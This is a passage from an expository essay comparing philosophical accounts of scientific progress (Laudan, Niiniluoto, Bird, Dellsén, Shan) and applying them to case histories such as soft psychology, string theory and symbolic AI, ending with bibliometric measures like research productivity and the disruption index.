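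Deciding how much each kind of problem should count is difficult. Shan's *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* gives an easy case, in which a theory with 50 solved problems and 10 outstanding ones beats a theory with 10 solved and 50 outstanding. But suppose theory A has solved 50 empirical problems and faces 10 conceptual problems, while theory B has solved 30 and faces 2. If all problems count equally, subtracting the conceptual problems from the solved ones gives A 40 and B 28. If a conceptual problem counts three times as much as an empirical one, A gets 20 and B gets 24. Even the counting is unclear, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that calculating the orbit of Mars could be one problem or infinitely many, one for each moment when somebody might ask where Mars is.

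For Laudan, the importance of a problem depends on the research tradition, a set of assumptions about what exists in some domain and how researchers should study it. The tradition also determines what counts as a problem and what would solve it. Oddly, this means a field can progress without changing any of its theories, if its members decide that a stubborn problem was never a real one.

Laudan's main argument for judging progress by problems solved is that researchers can apply this standard. He thought so many successful theories had turned out to be false that nobody could tell whether a current theory was true or even closer to the truth. But researchers can tell which problems they have solved by their own criteria.

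By Laudan's standard, a theory can count as progress even if it solves a problem that does not exist. The fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory that explained how the blood did this would have been progress, because Oresme's contemporaries would have accepted both the problem and the solution. Alexander Bird, who raised this objection in 2007, also imagines a field that spends decades drawing answers from a false theory and then replaces it with a true one. At first the true theory has solved fewer problems, so Laudan would have to call the change a step backwards. Laudan left truth out of his standard deliberately, because he wanted one that people could apply.

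Researchers may also fail to recognise progress in their own field. Gregor Mendel's work on peas, now regarded as the founding work of genetics, dates from 1865, but other researchers studying heredity did not recognise its importance until 1900.

### Closeness to the truth

In the nineteenth century, John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson concluded that they contain electrons, spread through a positively charged substance. Rutherford put the positive charge into a small nucleus, and Bohr put the electrons into fixed orbits around it. All four theories are false, yet each improved on the one before. Karl Popper explained this by arguing that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

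Popper defined closeness to the truth by comparing what theories imply. The better theory has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose the new theory implies a truth $t$ that the old one does not. Since the new theory is false, it also implies some falsehood $f$, and so it implies the false statement "$f$ and $t$". The old theory cannot imply that statement, because it would then imply $t$. The new theory has therefore gained a false consequence too. A similar argument shows that a false theory cannot lose false consequences without also losing true ones.

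The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on progress, measures distance instead. He starts with a question and a list of possible complete answers, exactly one of which, $h^*$, is true. A theory $g$ allows one or more of these answers, and its truthlikeness is

$$Tr(g, h^*) = 1 - a\,D_{\min}(h^*, g) - b\,D_{\text{sum}}(h^*, g).$$

$D_{\min}$ is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer that $g$ allows. $D_{\text{sum}}$ is the sum of the distances from the truth to all the answers that $g$ allows, divided by the same sum for all possible answers, so it penalises vagueness. The weights $a$ and $b$ reflect how much we care about each.

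A field with a false theory can move away from the truth by accepting a correct result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the number of planets, which is 8. Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 20, and a theory is scored on how close its best answer is to 8 (weight $a = 2/3$) and on the combined distance of all its answers from 8 (weight $b = 1/3$). The false theory "9 or 20" scores 0.93, because 9 is nearly right. Someone who holds it and then learns the true statement "8 or 20" must conclude "20", the only answer that fits both. That scores 0.56, below the 0.67 for complete ignorance.

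Since nobody knows the true answer, $h^*$, beforehand, Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from estimated progress. To estimate a theory's truthlikeness, researchers can work out how truthlike it would be under each possible answer, weight each result by that answer's probability given the evidence, and add them up. Niiniluoto replies to Laudan that a standard can be worth having even if we can only estimate how well a field meets it, though the evidence may mislead us.

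Miller's objection to this approach is harder to answer, because the ranking of two theories can depend on the language in which people state them. Suppose that today's weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "cold, rainy, windy", with one mistake, and another is "cold, dry, still", with three. We could instead describe the weather by whether it is hot, whether "hot" and "rainy" are both true or both false, and whether "hot" and "windy" are both true or both false. These terms carry the same information, but in them the first forecast is wrong on all three points and the second on only one. We naturally prefer the ordinary words for weather, but it is less clear which words to prefer when a scientific revolution has changed a field's basic concepts, and that is when an objective ranking would be most useful.

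### Knowledge

Bird holds that science progresses precisely when scientific knowledge accumulates. A true belief counts as knowledge only if it is properly supported. His best-known argument concerns René Blondlot, a French physicist whose unreliable observations led him to believe he had discovered a new radiation called N-rays. If N-rays had turned out to exist, Blondlot's belief would have been true, but Bird thinks it would plainly be wrong to call his work progress.

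Not everyone shares the intuition, and it may not support Bird's view. Darrell Rowbottom points out in *Scientific Progress* that Blondlot must also have held many false beliefs about his evidence, so someone who judges progress only by truth can deny that the episode was progress overall. Rowbottom also suggests that support matters only as a means of finding truths.

The succession of atomic theories is harder for Bird's account to explain, because Thomson's and Rutherford's theories were false and nobody can know something false. Bird replies that scientists did know that each theory was approximately true to a certain degree, and that they learned more precise truths of this kind as the theories improved.

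Dellsén and Norton, in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, argue that scientists hardly ever have such beliefs. A physicist who accepted Bohr's theory would have needed a concept of approximate truth precise enough to distinguish Bohr's theory from Rutherford's, a correct estimate of how close Bohr's theory was to the truth, and good grounds for that estimate. Physicists sometimes meet these conditions when they measure a single quantity, such as the speed of light, within ever smaller margins of error, but they did not meet them for theories of the atom. Bird could make the weaker claim that physicists knew Bohr's theory was closer to the truth than Rutherford's, but this knowledge wouldn't explain why they relied on Bohr's theory, because a theory can be closer to the truth than its predecessor and still be hopeless.

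### Understanding

For Dellsén, knowledge matters less than understanding. In Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, his definition of understanding rests on what he calls a dependency model, a representation of what a phenomenon depends on and what it does not. The law of the pendulum is a compact one. The time of a small swing is approximately

$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The formula gives the swing time for any length, and anyone can also see from it that the weight of the bob makes no difference. People understand a phenomenon better when their model becomes more accurate or more comprehensive. A field makes progress on it when scientists publish information that enables others to do so, which means that results a company keeps secret do not count.

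This definition separates understanding from accumulating facts. Around Berlin, the number of births outside city hospitals has risen along with the number of storks. Someone who establishes this correlation adds to our knowledge, and perhaps brings our theories a little closer to the truth, but learns nothing about what births depend on. Under this definition, understanding can also come before knowledge. In 1905, Einstein explained why tiny particles in a liquid jitter, using a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress immediately, whereas Bird would count it only once physicists had enough support for the theory.

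Dellsén's standard can seem too strict. He says that collecting data promotes progress but doesn't constitute it, because uninterpreted data convey no understanding. Bird's counterexample is the cataloguing of stars, which seems to advance astronomy even before anyone uses the catalogue to explain anything. Dellsén can reply that promoting progress may matter more than constituting a little of it, but he still has to deny that mapping a new part of the sky is itself progress.

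### Useful ways of working

The philosopher Yafeng Shan thinks that Kuhn and Laudan were right to begin with problems but paid too little attention to where good problems come from. Shan argues in *The Functional Approach* (2022) that science progresses if and only if scientists propose more useful exemplary practices. An exemplary practice is a particular way of defining and solving problems, including its concepts, experiments and patterns of reasoning. It is useful if others can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and raising new ones across different areas.

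Shan's main example is Mendel's work on peas. Early geneticists disagreed about how to state Mendel's laws, but they shared his way of crossing plants, sorting their traits and asking how each trait passed to the next generation. Carl Correns accepted the approach after repeating it successfully, while W. F. R. Weldon, who could not reproduce Mendel's distinction between dominant and recessive traits, resisted it. Shan concludes that a community can fail to see that a practice is useful, so his standard, unlike Laudan's, allows for progress that goes unnoticed, as Mendel's did for 35 years.

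Dellsén has two objections to Shan's account. First, physicists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries applied Newton's mechanics to one new phenomenon after another, and each application seems to have been progress, yet they were using a practice that already existed. Second, medieval doctors had a repeatable way of defining and solving problems with bloodletting, which could raise new questions about almost any disease. Shan can answer that this framework was not reliable. But it is hard to explain why it was unreliable without mentioning that bloodletting does not cure most diseases, which brings back the truth requirement he wanted to avoid.

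### The discovery of X-rays

In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen reported a new kind of ray that passed through flesh more easily than through bone. Bird uses the discovery against both Dellsén and Shan. He argues that scientists learned that these rays existed, and that this progress came from "the addition of knowledge and nothing more", without new understanding or a new way of working.

In *Science is more than knowing*, Shan denies that Röntgen's rays were new. He quotes A. A. C. Swinton, who pointed out in 1896 that Heinrich Hertz and Philipp Lenard had already found that rays from similar tubes could pass through metal films and mark photographic plates. This argument is weak, because Hertz and Lenard were studying cathode rays, which turned out to be streams of electrons. Shan argues more convincingly that Röntgen's work was a useful exemplary practice. Röntgen ran careful experiments that other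 scientists soon repeated, used them to rule out that the rays were ultraviolet light, and opened a line of research that spread across several disciplines. On this view, the work's later importance had much more to do with these achievements than with the existence of the rays.

Niiniluoto can agree with Bird. Accepting that X-rays exist brought physics closer to the truth, because the claim is true and informative. Röntgen also wrongly suggested that they were longitudinal waves, but his contemporaries treated this as speculation, so it had little effect on what the field accepted.

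Under Dellsén's definition, the discovery counts as some progress, despite Bird's claim. It showed that the rays pass through flesh more easily than through bone, which tells us something about what their passage depends on. Learning only that the rays exist would count as little progress. Dellsén could add that the discovery strongly promoted later progress, which nobody disputes.

Laudan's standard fits the discovery of X-rays worst. Nobody in 1894 had an unsolved problem that X-rays solved, and the discovery mainly created new problems. No rival theory could solve these either, so they were not anomalies in Laudan's sense and would not have lowered any theory's score. By his standard, physics hardly progressed until somebody explained the rays. No research programme predicted the rays either, so Lakatos could not credit one with the discovery.

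### A better translation system

Suppose a team trains a German-to-English translation program on ten times as many translated sentences as before, and its score on the field's standard test rises from 40 to 42 out of 100. The team publishes its method, and repeated runs confirm the gain, but nobody knows why the extra sentences help. The philosophers might dispute the verdicts below, which are inferences from their published definitions.

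Kuhn would probably see the team's result as ordinary puzzle-solving, particularly if earlier record holders had also used more data. Laudan would count it as progress in a research tradition whose central problem is to raise the score, but not in one whose central problem is to explain how people translate German sentences into English. Researchers in the latter tradition might even count the unexplained success as a new conceptual problem.

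By Niiniluoto's standard, the field has come slightly closer to the truth about how scores depend on data, but no closer to the truth about German or English, because nobody has changed a theory of either language. Nobody accepts the numbers inside the trained program as statements about language, so even if the program is called a better theory of translation than its predecessor, it is hard to say which question those numbers would be an answer to.

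Bird's standard is the easiest to apply here. The field has learned that this method scores 42. That belief is true and well supported, and knowing a fact does not require explaining it, so the result counts as a small amount of progress.

Dellsén holds that reliable prediction requires some grasp of what depends on what, even without an explanation, as when someone uses a barometer to forecast a storm. By this standard, if other teams can now predict roughly how much they will gain from more data, they understand such systems a little better, though they don't understand translation any better. Dellsén would not call any of this progress if the team had kept its method secret.

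For Shan, the answer depends on whether the idea was new. If training on far more data was a new practice, and researchers in speech recognition and other areas could adopt it, it may be a large step forward. If fifty teams had already done the same, this one proposed no new practice and, by his definition, made no progress. Lakatos would ask whether any theory had predicted the gain, and whether the prediction was surprising.

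### What has to be fixed beforehand

We can't use these standards to judge whether a field is heading in the right direction until someone has decided what it should get better at. Laudan's standard requires a tradition with a list of weighted problems, Niiniluoto's requires a question with its possible answers, and Dellsén's requires a phenomenon to be understood. Bird's standard lets us say that knowledge has grown without making such a choice, but not whether much of the new knowledge matters, since a field could add to its knowledge forever by testing slightly different systems.

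Shan disagrees, arguing in *Science is more than knowing* that a philosopher can define progress while leaving the aim of science open, as he does himself. He may be right about science as a whole, but judging a particular field still requires saying which problems a practice should be useful for. Kuhn wanted to measure progress from where a field started rather than by its distance from some final truth, but anyone who measures it this way still has to decide which of the field's abilities to compare with the past.

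The choice of standard matters especially in an engineering field, because the same work can aim at a device or at an explanation. Some philosophers define progress in practical terms. In 2014, Heather Douglas defined it as a growing capacity to predict, control and intervene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this in effect turns scientific progress into technological progress, but people who want a working translator may not see that as a problem. By Douglas's standard, the two points count as progress if the program also translates better outside the test.

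Suppose a funding agency can afford either another tenfold increase in data or a study of why more data helps. Someone who follows Douglas will probably pay for the data. Someone who follows Dellsén will prefer the study if its results are public. Someone who follows Shan will ask which project would give other researchers a method they could reuse. Bird's definition does not settle the choice, because either project would add to knowledge.

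## Case histories of fields under judgement

Lakatos and Laudan both presented their standards as descriptions of how good science has worked, and both illustrated them with episodes they had chosen themselves. By the mid-1980s Laudan had concluded that nobody, himself included, had tested such descriptions properly, and he joined a group of philosophers and historians who set out to do so. Other scholars applied the standards directly to active fields, from psychology to artificial intelligence, and someone working in the field usually replied.

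### Testing the standards against history

In 1986, Larry Laudan, the historians Rachel Laudan and Arthur Donovan, and five others published a plan to test theories of science. In *Mudança científica*, the Portuguese version of the paper, they complain that philosophers of science demanded rigorous tests from scientists but never ran any on their own theories. Typically, the inventor of a theory of science showed that it fitted a handful of famous revolutions, relied on other people's histories of them, and did not ask whether a rival theory would fit as well. Many so-called case studies just retold an episode in the theory's vocabulary, and the existing studies reached contradictory conclusions.

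The group tested individual claims from each theory instead of whole theories, because it is easy to find an episode that contradicts Kuhn or Lakatos on some point and hard to say exactly what either is committed to. They rewrote the claims in a common vocabulary, so that Kuhn's paradigms, Lakatos's research programmes and Laudan's research traditions all became "guiding assumptions". They also turned claims about how scientists should behave into claims about how scientists do behave.

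That last step looks like a mistake, since a rule can be good even if people break it. But Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan all believed that successful science mostly proceeds as it should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos himself counted it in favour of a theory of rationality if the theory made the history of science look largely rational, and against it if it did not. He had used this argument against Popper.

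The English original, Laudan's *Scientific Change*, lists the claims with page references to their sources. Lakatos claimed that scientists judge guiding assumptions largely by whether they lead to successful novel predictions, and Laudan that scientists judge them by the problems they solve. Some of the claims contradict each other. Kuhn thought competition between sets of guiding assumptions was the exception, whereas Lakatos, Laudan and Feyerabend thought it was the rule. Lakatos held that a new set always explains everything its predecessor explained, and the other three held that it seldom does. The group counted 14 such disagreements and 17 points of agreement, one of which was that scientists rarely or never give up their guiding assumptions merely because predictions fail.

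The tests appeared two years later in Donovan and Laudan's *Scrutinizing Science* (1988). Each contributor tested a cluster of theses against one episode. The chapter on Galileo examines which of five things led him to accept Copernicus's system: accuracy, solved problems, novel predictions, success outside the original domain, or predictions that came from its central assumptions rather than from ones invented for the purpose. The book also covers failures, which a study of only the famous revolutions would miss. These include polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities, and the theory of an expanding earth.

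The editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions exist in the physical sciences and matter there, as all the theorists had said. They saw no foundation for the claim that novel predictions are especially important, which is central to Lakatos's test, or for the claim that anomalies are insignificant. The second finding is more surprising, because the theorists had agreed almost unanimously that anomalies are insignificant, against Popper and against what most working scientists would have said.

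Later work by Stephen Brush, a historian of physics, partly restores the importance of prediction. His *Making 20th Century Science* examines cases including Mendeleev's periodic law, the structure of benzene, quantum mechanics and natural selection. It finds that scientists generally accepted theories for a combination of successful predictions and better explanations of old facts. If Brush is right, Lakatos's original definition of progress leaves out the explanations, which were part of what persuaded scientists. The definition could still be a better guide to which theories deserve acceptance, but then Lakatos could no longer use history to support it.

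The objections to the project concern its method more than its findings. *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, a seminar handout by Perry (2022), collects several. The philosopher Thomas Nickles argued in 1986 that powerful methods nearly always depend on the context and the subject, in which case there may be no general laws of scientific change to find. Perry adds that all the cases come from the physical sciences and that a single author judged each one. The editors admitted that contributors who studied biology had been less sure what the units of change were.

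Other critics objected that once the group had taken a thesis out of Kuhn's theory and reworded it, it was unclear what the thesis's failure showed about the theory. But those who accept this objection have to explain how else anyone could test such a theory.

A further weakness is that only four chapters, on Galileo, Ampère, the expanding earth and nuclear magnetic resonance, are mainly about the acceptability of guiding assumptions. If novel predictions had decided a quarter of all episodes in the history of science, four episodes drawn at random would include none of them with a probability of $0.75^4$, or about 32%. A few counterexamples can refute the claim that novel predictions are always decisive, but they are weak evidence about how often they are. *The Relevance of History to Philosophy of Science* (Hudson 2006) defends case studies against philosophers who deny that they can be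 rigorous evidence, and that denial does seem too strong. The project was the first to rule out some sweeping claims.

### Soft psychology

Paul Meehl, whose 1967 paper lay behind Lakatos's harsh footnote on the social sciences, was a clinical psychologist. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he argued that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology, do not accumulate. In his account, a new theory arouses enthusiasm and researchers apply it widely. Then negative and inconsistent results come in, its defenders make excuses, and people lose interest without anyone having refuted or established the theory.

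Meehl offered two explanations. One was that the subject is hard, and he listed twenty reasons why, among them that people differ, remember and react to being studied. He put much of the blame on the other, the habit of testing only whether there is some difference, which he had criticised in 1967. He returned to this in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), with data on about 57,000 Minnesota school leavers that he and David Lykken had analysed in the 1960s. They took 15 unremarkable facts about each student, such as family size, leisure activities and plans for college, and tested all 105 pairs for an association. Every pair had a statistically significant one. Meehl called this background of small real correlations, which makes such tests so easy to pass, the "crud factor".

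In another paper of 1990, *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl took up Lakatos's question of when a scientist may protect a theory by changing the belt. His answer was that the theory must have earned it, by making predictions that would have been a strange coincidence if it were badly wrong. He proposed a rough index of how much credit a prediction earns:

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{D}{S}\right)\left(1 - \frac{I}{S}\right),$$

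where $S$ is the range of results that were possible beforehand, $I$ is the part of that range the theory allows, and $D$ is how far the result fell outside the allowed part. Suppose a correlation could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so that $S = 2$. A theory that says only "positive" allows half the range and earns 0.5 at best. A theory that says "between 0.30 and 0.40" earns 0.95 if it is right, and still earns about 0.90 if the result is 0.50. The second theory has missed, and Meehl would nevertheless rather defend it than the first.

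In *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985), Ronald Serlin and Daniel Lapsley accepted most of Meehl's criticism but thought the problem was less serious than he did. They argued that the fault lies in testing against exactly zero, and that psychologists can fix this without abandoning statistical tests. A researcher would state in advance the predicted value and a margin that counts as good enough. Larger samples would then make the test harder for a wrong theory to pass, as in physics.

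Larry Hedges challenged the contrast with physics in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?* (1987). He compared how well repeated measurements agreed in particle physics and in the behavioural sciences and found the two about equally consistent. But consistent results don't show that a field is accumulating theory, and published studies may agree partly because journals reject conflicting results, as the poor replication rate in psychology suggests.

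Meehl's verdict is also not quite a Lakatosian one, because soft psychology has no common hard core. It is a collection of subjects that share a statistical habit, and Meehl showed that this habit makes it nearly impossible to tell which research programmes in the field are progressive.

### Realism in international relations

Political scientists argued about realism in fully Lakatosian terms in December 1997, when the *American Political Science Review* printed an attack on the theory together with five replies. Realists explain international politics by the struggle of states for power and security. Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979. He argued that because no government stands above the states, each must look after itself, and balances of power tend to form against any state that becomes too strong.

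John Vasquez, in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, focused on the realist claim that states balance against power. The historian Paul Schroeder had found that threatened states often did something else, such as hiding or joining the stronger side. Vasquez argued that realists had met such evidence with one amendment after another. Stephen Walt proposed that states balance against threats rather than power as such. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder proposed that states tie themselves too tightly to their allies when attack seems easier than defence, as in 1914, and leave the fighting to others when defence seems easier, as in the 1930s. Randall Schweller proposed that some states join the stronger side for profit. Vasquez complained that these amendments together cover balancing, failing to balance and doing the opposite of balancing, so some realist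 has an explanation for whatever states do. He added that realists would not say which version's failure would count against realism.

Some replies disputed the standard. Walt pointed out that philosophers of science had largely given up Lakatos's criterion, so failing it proves little. Others disputed how Vasquez had applied it. Waltz objected that Vasquez had grouped people with quite different assumptions into a single paradigm, and Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman objected that he did not follow Lakatos's own procedure. Christensen and Snyder defended their amendment as a real addition because it specifies the conditions under which each kind of mistake occurs.

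The verdict depends largely on whether realism is one programme or several. If it is one, Walt's theory is a repair to Waltz's. If Walt has his own programme, he is a rival who explained better than Waltz why most rich countries sided after 1945 with the United States, the stronger power, against the Soviet Union, which seemed more threatening. Vasquez draws the boundary widely and the realists draw it narrowly, as suits their arguments. But one part of his complaint holds wherever the boundary is drawn. The alliances of the Cold War, like those of 1914 and the 1930s, were already known to the people who built theories to explain them, so they were not novel facts in Lakatos's original sense. The realists needed to point to something they had predicted before anyone knew it, or at least something they had not designed their amendments to fit.

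### String theory

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, and its supporters hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. In *String Theory under Scrutiny*, published in *Physics World* in 2007, Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg judged it "not yet progressive". Both were philosophers at the London School of Economics, where Lakatos had worked, and they used a looser version of his test. In their version, a programme can advance along several dimensions, including the range of its successful predictions, its explanatory power and its power to unify. They granted that string theory had advanced in unification and explanation. But it had made no testable predictions, and successful predictions are what give us reason to believe a theory's untested claims.

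The philosopher Richard Dawid gave the most developed reply in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that physicists can have grounds for trusting a theory before any experiment has tested it. His grounds were that they had searched hard for alternatives and found none, that the theory had explained things it was not built to explain, and that earlier theories with the same advantages, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, had turned out well. These are all reasons of some kind, but the first gets stronger when nobody funds the alternatives, and the third depends on which earlier theories one remembers.

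Another defence of string theory is that it has already been useful. Physicists used its mathematics to calculate how easily an idealised hot fluid flows, and experiments in the 2000s found that the hot nuclear matter made in colliders flows almost as easily. This counts as a success if the programme is a set of mathematical tools, but it is little evidence for the programme if its hard core is that nature consists of strings, because physicists can use the tools without believing in strings.

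Branahl considers string theory stagnant but excuses it. He does not excuse a field that has plenty of data and no theory to explain them, because its theorists are free to try something else. By that standard, the psychologists Meehl criticized do not merit the same patience.

### Symbolic artificial intelligence

From the 1950s, most artificial intelligence researchers tried to produce intelligence by giving computers explicit facts and rules for manipulating symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked this approach since 1965, and in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) he called it a textbook case of a degenerating research programme.

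Dreyfus argued that the field had begun with impressive results in small domains, which its members took for first steps towards general intelligence. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written around 1970, could discuss and rearrange coloured blocks in a simulated world. It had complete information about its blocks, but nobody could extend it to ordinary life, where any fact may turn out to be relevant. Dreyfus thought that adding more facts would not help, because people cope with everyday situations through skills and a sense of what matters, which they do not hold as a list of facts.

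Defenders of symbolic AI thought the field might still make progress. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he believed earlier programs had failed from knowing too little. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a set of reviews of Dreyfus's book in 1996. John McCarthy, who named the field, defended the logical approach, which had meanwhile produced formal methods for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. In a review entitled *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, Joseph Strom and Lindley Darden rejected the charge that AI was degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

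By "degenerating" Dreyfus meant that a programme keeps meeting important phenomena that resist its techniques. This was not strictly Lakatos's charge, since Dreyfus said little about novel predictions. It is also hard to say what symbolic AI predicted, because its core was partly a claim about the mind and partly a plan for building machines, and a plan can succeed or fail without predicting any new fact. Laudan's standard of counting the unsolved problems that a rival has solved fits Dreyfus's argument much better.

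Later developments have supported Dreyfus's main point. Cyc accumulated millions of hand-written statements over several decades and did not become generally intelligent. The systems that now converse on almost any subject learned to do so from text, using neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths a computer adjusts during training. Dreyfus did not foresee this success. In 1992 he doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they shared something like human bodies and needs. His verdict on the programme was therefore better than his theory of why it would fail, which suggests that people can recognise that a programme is in trouble without understanding why.

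### Neural-network models of the brain

Thirty years later, Doerig, Sommers and nine colleagues (2022) used Lakatos to defend neural networks, this time as a way of explaining the brain. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, they answered critics who pointed out that the networks behave in unhuman ways. For example, a network can misclassify a photograph after a change too slight to fool a person. The critics concluded that such networks are false models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues replied that this refutes only one set of networks. They state the hard core as the claim that the brain's computations, representations and learning are best understood by modelling them in artificial neural networks. Every claim that a particular network resembles some part of the brain belongs to the protective belt.

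Doerig and colleagues then follow the programme's protective belt over time. In the early 2010s, the networks that researchers compared with the visual system passed signals in only one direction and learned from large numbers of photographs labelled by people. Neuroscientists objected that the brain also has backward and sideways connections and that children don't need millions of labels. Researchers added such connections, and the models matched the later parts of the brain's response better. They then trained networks without labels, and these matched the brain about as well as the networks trained with them. Doerig and colleagues call such objections signposts, not roadblocks, and judge the programme "highly progressive".

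Repairs of this kind are weak evidence by Lakatos's standard, because researchers already knew about the backward connections and added them to remove a misfit. Two other results are stronger evidence, because in each the network led to a fact that nobody had expected. In the first, researchers used networks to design artificial images that should excite chosen neurons, and these images made the neurons fire more strongly than any natural image had. The second concerns part of the macaque brain region that responds to objects, which had no known speciality. Bao and colleagues used a trained network to work out what dimensions objects might vary along, and found that neurons in this "no-man's land" responded along those dimensions.

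The paper also contains evidence to the contrary. Around 2014 the networks that did best on engineering tests also predicted brain activity best, but this stopped being true of later networks. On a measure that respects the order of the brain's visual areas, agreement between networks and the brain has been falling for years. Doerig and colleagues infer that their field needs its own models and measures instead of borrowing them from engineers. A critic could take the same trend as a sign that the early match was partly luck. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict brain responses well for the wrong reasons, for instance by relying on texture where people rely on shape, and that the networks explain very few findings from experimental psychology.

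This programme's boundary is also wide, since Doerig and colleagues would include most networks that anyone can use to test a hypothesis about the brain. They also note that a network can, in principle, implement a symbolic system, in answer to the objection that networks cannot handle symbols as people do. That is true, but it means somebody could build a network with whatever mechanism neuroscientists discover, and the programme could then claim the discovery. Lakatos allowed a programme's core to be irrefutable, but he didn't intend it to be compatible with every rival, because then no rival could ever beat it.

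### Boundaries, judges and deadlines

Disagreements over where a programme begins and ends are hard to settle by studying it, since researchers seldom write down what they refuse to give up. In Doerig and colleagues' field, the verdict depends heavily on where that boundary is drawn. Had they taken the core to be that the visual system works like a one-way network trained on labelled photographs, the same decade of research would read as a string of retreats. Either description can be given honestly, so a fair judge could try both and trust a verdict more if it is the same each time. The charge against symbolic AI passes this check fairly well, because writing down more facts and writing better rules both stalled at common sense. The charge against realism depends a good deal more on the boundary.

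Most of the people judging these fields also had a stake in the outcome. Vasquez had criticised realism since the early 1980s, Dreyfus had opposed symbolic AI for a quarter of a century, and Doerig and colleagues were assessing their own work, using examples that they acknowledge come mostly from vision. Each also chose the evidence for their own assessment. Meehl is a partial exception because he was criticising his own colleagues. The *Scrutinizing Science* project did the most to separate the two roles. Most of the people who examined its episodes had not proposed the theories being tested, though Larry Laudan, whose own theory was among them, helped to draft the theses.

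How long to wait before judging a field matters most when the field has been quiet for years. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest neural networks could not learn some elementary distinctions. Most researchers and funders turned to symbolic AI. Someone who applied Lakatos's test in 1975 would have found few new predictions from neural networks, a flourishing rival, and a proof that looked damaging. They would have judged the field "degenerating" and, following Lakatos, advised foundations to stop funding it. The revival began in the 1980s, when researchers found practical ways to train networks with several layers, and the great successes came only after 2010.

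Waiting longer would not always have helped, as Cyc shows. It would help if the people in a programme said beforehand what they expected and by when, but few of those discussed here did. One exception was Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, who forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By 1967 the forecast had clearly failed, and Dreyfus used it effectively in his criticism of AI. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, using fast search and hand-written rules for evaluating positions.

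## Counting papers and citations to measure a field's progress

Vasquez, Dreyfus and the other critics of particular fields picked their own evidence. Counting publications leaves less room for that, because researchers can set a rule in advance, apply it to millions of papers and let others repeat the count. They still have to choose a database, decide which entries are research and interpret the number, and most disputes about such counts concern those choices.

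### Research productivity

Economists judge a factory by dividing what it makes by what goes into it. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University and three colleagues did the same for research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the outcome}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that a general rise in salaries would not count as extra research effort.

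Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. Since the early 1970s manufacturers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. By the 2010s, keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by nearly 7% a year. They found that it also fell in crop and medical research. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

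The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity would have risen enormously. Percentages make sense for an economy, where living standards have long grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, but many fields have no convention of measuring progress this way. In the invented film-review benchmark, the record rose from 87.0% to 88.4%. That is a 1.6% rise in accuracy or an 11% fall in errors, and the two would give very different estimates of productivity.

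Researchers also get no credit for work outside the chosen outcome, such as cutting a chip's power consumption. Even so, an 18-fold rise in effort is hard to dismiss, and it matters to anyone paying for the next doubling of density. It doesn't show whether chip makers were right to pursue density, because progress can get more expensive whether or not a field has chosen its goal well.

### The disruption index

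Few fields have an outcome as easy to track as chip density, but papers in nearly every field have reference lists. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index that uses these lists to measure whether a new work replaces the work it builds on. They reasoned that if a new work makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without also citing the works in its reference list.

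For a given paper, let $F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $B$ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $R$ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. In simplified form, the index is

$$D = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}.$$

If $F = 6$, $B = 3$ and $R = 1$, then $D = (6-3)/10 = 0.3$. The index runs from −1, when all later papers cite the paper together with its predecessors, to 1, when they all cite the paper and none of its predecessors.

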